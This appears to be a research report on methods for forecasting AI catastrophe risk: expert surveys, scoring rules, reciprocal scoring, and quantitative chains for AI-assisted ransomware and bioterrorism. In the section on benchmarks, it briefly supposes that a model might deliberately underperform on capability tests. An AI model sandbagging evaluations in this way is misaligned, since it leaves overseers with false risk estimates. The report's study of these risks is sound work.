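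Death was also only one of ten kinds of harm that the Delphi experts had to consider. Under the instructions in MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, they had to rate a risk by the highest level that any kind of harm might reach. A risk could therefore be catastrophic without killing anyone, for example through a global loss of privacy or a worldwide breakdown of trust in what is true. If each of the ten kinds had an independent 1% chance of reaching the top level, the chance that at least one did would be 9.6%. LEAP asked about political harm separately. Assuming rapid AI progress, its median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

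LEAP's harm event is a better comparison because it requires either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the Delphi study's threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion. Any single AI-driven event that met the Delphi threshold would therefore also count for LEAP. LEAP's experts gave their event about a 16% chance by 2031 from all causes together, while the Delphi experts gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone and at least 10% for 17 other risks. So the height of the threshold can't fully explain why the estimates differ.

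One remaining difference is that LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi study asked how much harm each risk would do over five years. Small losses can add up. One Delphi expert wrote that practical measures would struggle to keep the cost of intentional and unintentional discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. The Saeri team had originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year. (The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to be severe and too small to be catastrophic.)

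Experts also disagreed about which losses to blame on AI. One gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, so fewer of them get transplants and more die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or only the excess over the number expected with the best alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that these patients couldn't get. If millions of people use a technology every day, counting all the deaths could give a very large total even if the technology did more good than harm.

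Differences in the period covered explain little of the gap between these estimates. The Delphi study and LEAP's estimate for catastrophe by 2030 both cover about five years. The biology study's 0.3% is for a single year, but over five years that would be only about 1.5%. The Delphi category of weapons and cyberattacks includes biological weapons, and its threshold for deaths is ten times the biology study's. Most of the Delphi category's 21% must therefore come from other weapons, cyberattacks or harms other than death, unless the two groups of experts disagree very strongly about biology.

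The way the experts gave their answers may have raised the figures further. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread 100 points evenly over five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts distributed their points differently for different risks instead of always spreading them evenly, but the five-level format could still have raised their estimates. Anyone using whole points also can't give a probability between zero and 1%, the range that contains most of the estimates in the biology study.

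The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. The difference probably matters a good deal here, because Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

Finally, the two studies recruited different kinds of experts. Murphy and colleagues recruited LEAP's experts from several fields, and many of these experts don't work on AI risk. Nearly all the Delphi experts had at least two years' experience in AI risk. The Delphi organisers invited 826 people, of whom 163 took part, and the rest of the panel joined through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Each Delphi expert rated only the risks they knew best. People who study AI weapons are probably more worried about them than their colleagues are, but they may also know more, so a higher estimate doesn't by itself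 show bias.

### What the 10% figures can support

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. One framework the study cites covers dam safety, where engineers can partly check their estimates against records of earlier failures and measurements of the structure. The Delphi figures have no such check. The study warns that they summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The figures are a good reason to look closely at the risks, but a regulator would need more evidence before treating 10% as a measured value.

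Adding up the 18 risks would also be wrong, because the categories overlap and one disaster could set off others. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all the catastrophes happened together or not at all, it would be no higher than the chance of the most likely one, about 21.5%. The experts never estimated the joint probability, so the study gives no basis for narrowing this range.

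The study also doesn't give a clear order of priority. The average severity of the top five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. When all 272 experts could name the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%. Assuming practical measures were taken lowered the average severity of every risk by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points, even though the risks range from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals. Such measures may help about equally against every risk, or experts may have moved some points down a level whenever a question assumed better policy, much as the biology experts may have raised their estimates for any frightening scenario.

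The environmental estimate is especially hard to interpret. The experts put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm from AI by 2030 at 12%, even with practical measures in place. For damage to nature, "catastrophic" means devastation on the scale of a continent or worse, which data centres seem very unlikely to cause in five years. The experts may have been thinking of financial costs instead, or a few very high answers may have raised the average, as only 34 people rated this risk.

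LEAP's panel and the Delphi experts could largely settle why their estimates differ by answering each other's questions. If LEAP's experts also gave weapons and cyberattacks about 21% on the 100-point scale, the difference would come mainly from the question rather than the choice of panel. The organisers could also ask a random half of each panel a plain yes-or-no question about an event that kills more than a million people. This would show how much of the 21% comes from other kinds of harm and from the five-box format.

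## How can a forecast be checked when the outcome comes late or never?

Two experts whose estimates of the chance of a rare harm differ fivefold will probably both look right for decades. Suppose Vera puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year and Hugo puts it at 1.5%, the two medians from the biology study. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is then $0.997^{10} \approx 97\%$ by Vera's figure and $0.985^{10} \approx 86\%$ by Hugo's, so ten such years should surprise neither of them.

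An observer who started out undecided should now favour Vera, but only by 97 to 86, or about 53% to 47%. The odds would reach 20 to 1 in her favour only after almost 250 quiet years. An epidemic next year would favour Hugo by 5 to 1, but governments ask for such forecasts because they hope to prevent the epidemic. Prizes for accuracy don't help much either, because the difference in scores is too small to give anyone a reason to think harder. In a quiet year, Vera's Brier score is 0.000009 and Hugo's is 0.000225.

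The forecasts would be easier to check if they covered more events. If Vera and Hugo disagreed in the same way about 100 unrelated events every year, Vera would expect about three of them to happen in ten years and Hugo about 15, and the count would nearly always show who was closer. But harms from language models are related, because they depend on the same few models and the same defences.

Other forecasts take too long to settle, or nobody can ever settle them. Most people who answer a question about 2100 will be dead by then, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government rejected. Researchers have therefore tried using other people's judgement in place of the missing outcome.

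### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward accuracy without knowing the outcome. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and earns more the closer the prediction is. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same.

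Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. In each case, no forecaster would gain by changing their answer alone, because they would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the others can win only by doing it too. This assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same number.

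A shared bias is harder to deal with. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information equals the truth $\theta$ plus a random error $\varepsilon_i$ that averages zero. Suppose instead that everyone's information is also wrong by the same amount $b$. Forecaster $i$ then reports $x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$, and the distance from the average report is

$$x_i - \bar{x} = \varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

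The bias has dropped out, so the organiser pays exactly the same prizes for the wrong answer as for the right one.

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who notices the bias has a reason not to correct for it. A LEAP panelist who correctly expected a FrontierMath score above 90% would have done better by giving the panel's median of 75%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters shouldn't expect to gain by assuming that people with strong records are biased. This argument is weaker for AI, where superforecasters have made large errors in the same direction.

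Private information causes a similar problem, because a fact that the other team doesn't know won't affect its answer. The suggested remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$. But this won't work when a forecaster is an engineer who has seen the results of an unreleased model, since nobody outside the company can find them. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team. Organisers can make this harder by keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

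### Does reciprocal scoring work?

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would have answers within a month, about COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar subjects. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. The first group could win prizes for forecasts close to the outcome, the second for forecasts close to those of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and could win prizes for being close to the outcome.

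| Group | Error of best guess | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

(These are group medians, and lower is better. Zero is the lottery group's mean error, and one unit is its standard deviation.)

On best guesses, the two groups with accuracy prizes did about equally well, and both beat the lottery group. Across all five quantiles, people who tried to match superforecasters did slightly worse than those who tried to match the outcome. But this second measure is a poor one because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each quantile, which rewards entering the same best guess five times rather than giving an honest range.

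People who try to predict a skilled group's answers can forecast outcomes about as accurately as people who try to predict the outcomes directly, at least when the skilled group is good at the questions. In this experiment, the superforecasters had the smallest errors of all, and the outcomes were less than four weeks away. The experiment couldn't test what happens when the skilled group is badly wrong, which is the main worry about forecasts of rare or distant harms.

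A second study used the method on questions nobody can settle. In August 2020, 22 forecasters with excellent records, in two teams, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, then estimated the number again for each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues told them to assume the government adopted each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This wording kept them from treating a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic had got worse.

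The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (identical rankings would give 1). They thought the most effective option, a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, but by only 15% on average.

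The teams' forecasts of deaths without new policies could be checked, and they were far too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021 alone. Agreement between the teams therefore did not guarantee accuracy. The estimates of lives saved may also have been too low, since a policy that prevents a tenth of deaths saves more people in a worse epidemic.

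The ranking could still be right. Later studies of real policies also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people and tracing contacts did relatively little. But several found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked these as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states used.

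### Questions that a later panel will settle

Another approach is to ask what experts will say in the future. When no data source can settle a LEAP question, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the closing date. For some questions, forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion itself.

One of these is the LEAP question about what percentage of the panel will choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, as the best match for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. Descriptions of the scenarios fill most of the three pages after the question. A capability counts whether or not anyone uses it, but AI must be able to do the work reliably and for no more than a human professional's pay. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?"

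In the first version of their report, published in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A footnote instead described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The survey had asked for a share of people, not a probability.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and a writer there who uses the name titotal explained why it matters. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it comes, the expert thinks 85% of the panel will recognise it and say "rapid". If it doesn't, 20% will say "rapid" anyway. The average share to expect is

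$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 35\%.$$

The share is therefore not the probability. This expert expects the vote to be close to either 85% or 20%, but 35% gives the lowest expected penalty because the institute scores such answers by squared error. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

The footnote's version can produce another number. Suppose the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and gives "rapid" a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" will be the most common answer is then 36%.

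Nor can anyone recover the experts' probabilities from the published average. If $s$ is the expected share, $a$ the share who will say "rapid" if it comes and $b$ the share who will say so if it doesn't, the probability of rapid progress is

$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

With $s = 23\%$, the values in the example ($a = 85\%$ and $b = 20\%$) give a probability of about 5%. If experts instead expected a divided panel that rarely raised false alarms, with $a = 60\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the probability would be about 33%.

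This range affects the overall risk implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's later estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 under the same scenarios (10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow). If everything short of rapid progress counts as slow, the overall risk is 2.4% when rapid progress has a 5% chance and 4.6% when it has a 33% chance.

After talking to titotal, the institute corrected all three passages. The report now describes 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast of progress impossible to score. Ezra Karger, who worked on both *Reciprocal Scoring* and LEAP, added that someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what colleagues will say.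 He also argued that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

The correction fixed the description, but respondents had already given their answers. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took the survey, said that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The 23% is therefore a mixture of expected shares and ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that economists gave very rapid progress a 14% chance, but they were a different group of people, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

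For future surveys, titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that it will be the panel's most common answer, and then for the share of the panel that will choose it if it comes true. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used wording closer to the second question when it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This is a probability, but it is about the panel's future opinion, so someone who expects the panel to relax its standards could give the same answer as someone who expects the technology to arrive.

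LEAP's panel will also change. If it is unavailable or very different in 2030, the institute will recruit a new one with 40% computer scientists, although only 22% of the experts in the first three surveys came from that field. Since the fields gave similar forecasts, this difference may not matter much. A change in what people consider impressive could matter more, and recruiting the right mix of professions would not correct for that.

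### Indirect checks

One can also test forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. A good record on next year's benchmark scores shows that a forecaster follows the field and knows how uncertain to be about such scores, but not that they can tell a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% one. Showing that would take something like the thousand forecasts of unlikely events needed to separate Vera from Hugo. In the XPT, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views of long-run risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the dispute over that risk.

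In LEAP's public sample, too, accuracy on other subjects was only weakly related to people's AI forecasts, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.27. More accurate people expected somewhat less progress in drug discovery and self-driving cars but more investment in AI.

Early indicators can provide evidence sooner if forecasters agree on them in advance. Suppose Hugo gives a 60% chance that, within three years, investigators will document a serious attempt to make a dangerous virus with a model's help, and Vera gives 20%. A documented attempt would favour Hugo by 3 to 1. If investigators document none in that time, the evidence would favour Vera by 2 to 1. Without this indicator, it would take 57 years with no epidemic to get evidence that strong in her favour.

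However, this would show only who was right about attempts. Vera might accept that people will try and still think nearly all will fail. Good indicators are also hard to find, as the concerned and sceptical forecasters discovered when they looked for cruxes in 2023. Unless the two sides agree beforehand, each can also decide afterwards that it had expected the result.

The last check is whether a person's answers fit together. LEAP's basic version removes quantiles in an impossible order and raises any FrontierMath forecast below the existing record, because the record can't fall. These and similar corrections affect less than 1% of forecasts, so passing this check means very little. A harder test would be to ask Hugo about the whole decade. If the risk stays at 1.5% a year, he should say about 14%. If he says 4%, he has to change one of his answers or explain why he expects the risk to fall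 so steeply. But Vera would pass the same test by saying 3%, so the test can't show which of them is right.

Comparing an expert's answers with one another can show that the expert has misread a question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert should then predict that about 35% of the panel will say "rapid", so an answer of 23% suggests a misreading. If the survey form compared these answers as people entered them, it could prompt the expert to reread the question.

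## How are test scores turned into estimates of risk?

A conditional forecast can give the risk a model would pose if it reached one test score. If next year's model gets a different score, someone has to ask the experts again. Risk modellers try to avoid this by breaking a harm into steps, asking experts about each step and calculating the total risk. If the experts also estimate how each step depends on a benchmark score, anyone with a new model's score can work out the risk those estimates imply.

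### Building the chain

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-stage method for estimating risk. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, and developed the method by applying it to cyberattacks.

The first stage is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The lists of these types for cybersecurity allowed 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team favours those that are realistic, have often happened before and would probably involve useful help from a language model.

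The second stage is to list the quantities that determine the harm. For deliberate misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

If an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each estimated assuming the earlier steps worked.

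In the third stage, the modellers estimate every quantity assuming that attackers get no help from AI. They use crime statistics, company reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer.

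Suppose an insurer wants to model a type of online fraud against small firms. Without AI, 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly harm is

$$20 \times 50 \times 0.04 \times \$100{,}000 = \$4 \text{ million}.$$

The fourth stage links each quantity to a benchmark. The team prefers benchmarks to trials with people because anyone can cheaply rerun a benchmark on each new model. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the attack and can be ranked by difficulty, and the best models must still score far below perfect on it.

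In the fifth stage, experts imagine a model that solves a particular task and every easier one more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate what each quantity would be if the attackers had full access to that model. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from score to risk. In the team's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the chance of success without a model was 25%. Experts thought it would rise to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve every task in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

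The insurer's experts might estimate that a model able to solve the third of five tasks would increase the number of groups to 30, the attempts to 60, the chance of success to 6% and the cost to $110,000. The yearly harm would then be about $11.9 million, nearly triple the earlier total, even though none of the four quantities rose by more than half.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and the sixth stage combines these by simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a random value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Using one expert per run avoids combining one person's assumptions about the attackers with another's about the defences.

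Suppose the insurer's experts are 90% sure that each true value lies between half and twice their best guess. Their 90% range is then 15 to 60 for the number of groups and 3% to 12% for the chance of success. The yearly harm is $0.7 million if all four quantities are at the bottom of their ranges and $190 million if all four are at the top.

Both extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because an overestimate of one quantity will often cancel an underestimate of another. Suppose there are $n$ quantities, each uncertain by a factor of $k$ in both directions, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The total is then uncertain by a factor of

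$$k^{\sqrt{n}} \ \text{if the errors are unrelated, and} \quad k^{n} \ \text{if they all go the same way.}$$

For the insurer, these factors are $2^2 = 4$ and $2^4 = 16$. The 90% range for the total is therefore $3 million to $48 million if the errors are unrelated, and $0.7 million to $190 million if they move together. With ten quantities, the factors would be about 9 and 1,024.

The average harm also changes, from about $17 million if the errors are unrelated to $49 million if they move together, even though the best guesses are the same. This is because multiplying an estimate by 16 adds far more money than dividing it by 16 removes. An official who wants to know the expected harm therefore needs to know how the errors are related, which is much harder to estimate than any single quantity.

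### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the best-equipped states. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which consists of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) against small firms. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion under the IDEA protocol. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this scenario cost $10,000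 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts.

Without AI, the ransomware model has ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. The researchers compared this with other evidence. Their figures imply that the groups, with about 100 members in total, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate per person, the estimated 3,000 people in the business would collect about $600 million, fairly close to one published estimate of $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. But a model with half as many attempts and twice the chance of success would match that estimate equally well.

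The estimates with AI are far less certain. If attackers use the best AI of late 2025, the language models' answers for this scenario give a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold difference. If attackers use a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the language models did, sometimes more than ten times as large. A few very high values dominated their simulated results, so the average was above the 75th percentile. They agreed more closely on probabilities than on the number of attackers or the amount of damage. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was only a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

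Late-2025 AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language models' explanation for the reduction was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But some of the reduction comes from the models' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. This difference lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

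Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and the wide ranges support that advice. They are more hopeful about comparisons within a scenario. In the ransomware model, for example, the steps where attackers most often fail change as AI improves, and knowing this could help a firm decide where to spend its security budget.

### Epidemics caused by one person

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) built a similar chain for epidemics in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. Its six quantities are the number of people with each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

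Righetti then supposed that tests of a future model had produced two results. A trial had found that the model raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a panel of experts had judged its help with planning an attack to be satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards, and the brackets show 90% ranges:

| | Without these abilities | With them |
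|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The 12,000 additional deaths are an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them nobody would die, and in a few an epidemic might kill millions.

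The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thought were less likely to try. He also assumed that people without a biology doctorate would become twice as likely to try if an attack were easier, which no test of a model's knowledge can check. Without that assumption, his rounded inputs give a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.6% instead of 1.0%.

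Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates in the spring of 2025. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft with his numbers and reasoning, which probably drew their answers towards his. Among the six subject experts alone, the median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

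The reviewers' uncertainty grew with each step of the chain, as in the insurer's example. For the number of capable people, the top of their typical range was about ten times the bottom. For the chance of an epidemic it was about a hundred times the bottom, and for deaths about a thousand times.

GovAI has also studied worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of respondents estimated how the risk would change if one AI capability became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold.

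### Attacks that nobody modelled

Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance met in 2026 to discuss the weaknesses of such calculations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the problems they considered unsolved. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's studies, co-authored the paper, which means that many of these criticisms come from people who want the method to succeed.

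Nine scenarios can't cover every kind of cyberattack, so the total leaves out the harm from the rest. The workshop therefore concluded that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is already too high and can help to compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a language model is safe enough to release.

New kinds of attack are also hard to estimate. If amateurs have never attacked a certain type of target, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The experts would have to invent a number with no past cases to guide them. Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period their models cover. That assumption is reasonable for one year but would be a poor one for a forecast of several years.

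Unusually large attacks are also hard to include. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average harm of an attack, not the size of the worst one. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, the estimate will probably be too low.

### Steps that affect each other

A language model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. To account for this, a modeller has to consider how every pair of quantities in the risk model is related. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten quantities form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified.

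SaferAI's method deals with part of the problem, because it estimates each step's chance of success given a benchmark score and success at the previous step. But it doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. If the insurer's fraud attracted 60 groups instead of 30, the yearly harm would double to about $24 million.

Righetti's model shows how large such effects can be. If about 10% of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million were willing to try, with no change in skill, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

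Defenders also react, but SaferAI's models hold defences constant as AI improves because SaferAI thinks attackers will probably adopt it faster. Adding each defensive response to a risk model would require another uncertain estimate. Modellers could instead keep the model simple and revise it often. Workshop participants generally wanted revisions whenever important evidence changed, such as when a much stronger AI model was released, rather than only on fixed dates. But they doubted that the field had the money and staff to keep up.

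### When models outgrow the benchmark

The cyber study's estimates for current AI assume that it could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, the figures the team used in October 2025. By the end of that year, the best Cybench score was far higher. Once several models solve nearly all of Cybench, the curve from score to risk can't extend any further, so a much stronger model gets the same risk estimate as a slightly stronger one. BountyBench scores have more room to rise, and the human experts' estimates also depended more on them, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are closer to real attacks.

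Some quantities have no suitable benchmark. To estimate the size of a ransom, the team used Cybench because it includes encryption tasks, but acknowledged that both benchmarks probably had little to do with what victims pay.

A score can also be too low because the testers didn't get the model's best performance, or because the model deliberately did badly. This would lower the estimates in every scenario, so adding more scenarios would not average out the error.

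### Is the calculation better than a direct guess?

A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that experts would do better if they saw everything a new model could do and then estimated the total damage directly. They can then allow for a sudden rise in attacks when a crime becomes very profitable, which simple multiplication leaves out. The reader still wanted experts to explain their reasoning, with calculations if they found them useful.

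SaferAI defends calculating risk on the grounds that it makes the assumptions visible, so critics can dispute a particular number. It cites WASH-1400, a 1975 study of nuclear reactors that calculated the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures. Critics attacked its figures, and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults added more risk than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such faults.

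The comparison with reactors is a good reason to write assumptions down but a weaker reason to trust the totals. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail or be misused in ways nobody has listed. Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models would help when the data are poor, because results that look precise can depend heavily on a few weak guesses.

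Researchers could compare the two approaches on an outcome measurable within a year, such as reported ransomware losses. One group of experts could forecast the losses directly while another estimated the steps leading to them, though the result might not apply to catastrophes.

Validation is among the least developed parts of the field, according to the workshop. Even for smaller attacks, records are inconsistent about the damage and seldom show whether the attackers used AI. Trials can at least test individual steps. For example, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), produced at the request of the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how access to AI affects people with less than expert skill. A modeller could compare the results of such trials with the experts' estimates for the same steps.

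SaferAI has also made a prediction that outsiders could check. One of its ransomware models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will launch many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. If no such increase appeared, that would be evidence against the model, but an increase would be harder to interpret because defences and criminals' methods change at the same time as AI.

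Many workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models with different assumptions, as climate science does. Two models' estimates of the damage might differ tenfold, yet both might show the same safeguard reducing it most. That shared result is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same few experts and benchmarks. The participants did not settle how to combine models with conflicting results, or how much validation a model needs before a government relies on it.

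## Can language models take the experts' place?

SaferAI's human panel covered only one of its nine cyberattack scenarios, and language models simulated the experts for the other eight. If models simulate experts well, a government could have an estimate for every risk it worries about and update it whenever a company releases a stronger model. But most of the evidence on how well models forecast comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months, on subjects such as share prices, politics and sport.

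### Contests on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

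The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round on 21 July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark, reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had known outcomes by August 2026. On those questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, slightly better than the market.

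In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the gap between the best system, Cassi AI's, and the superforecasters on the main leaderboard was 0.41, meaning that a gap of that size would often appear by chance between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi AI's system writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In a survey published that February, superforecasters on the LEAP panel had predicted that AI would beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the median expert had said 2030.

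Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. The people are ten professional forecasters, and the AI systems ("bots") can't see their answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, then compared the bots' pooled forecasts with the professionals' on the 99 questions both teams had answered.

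| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
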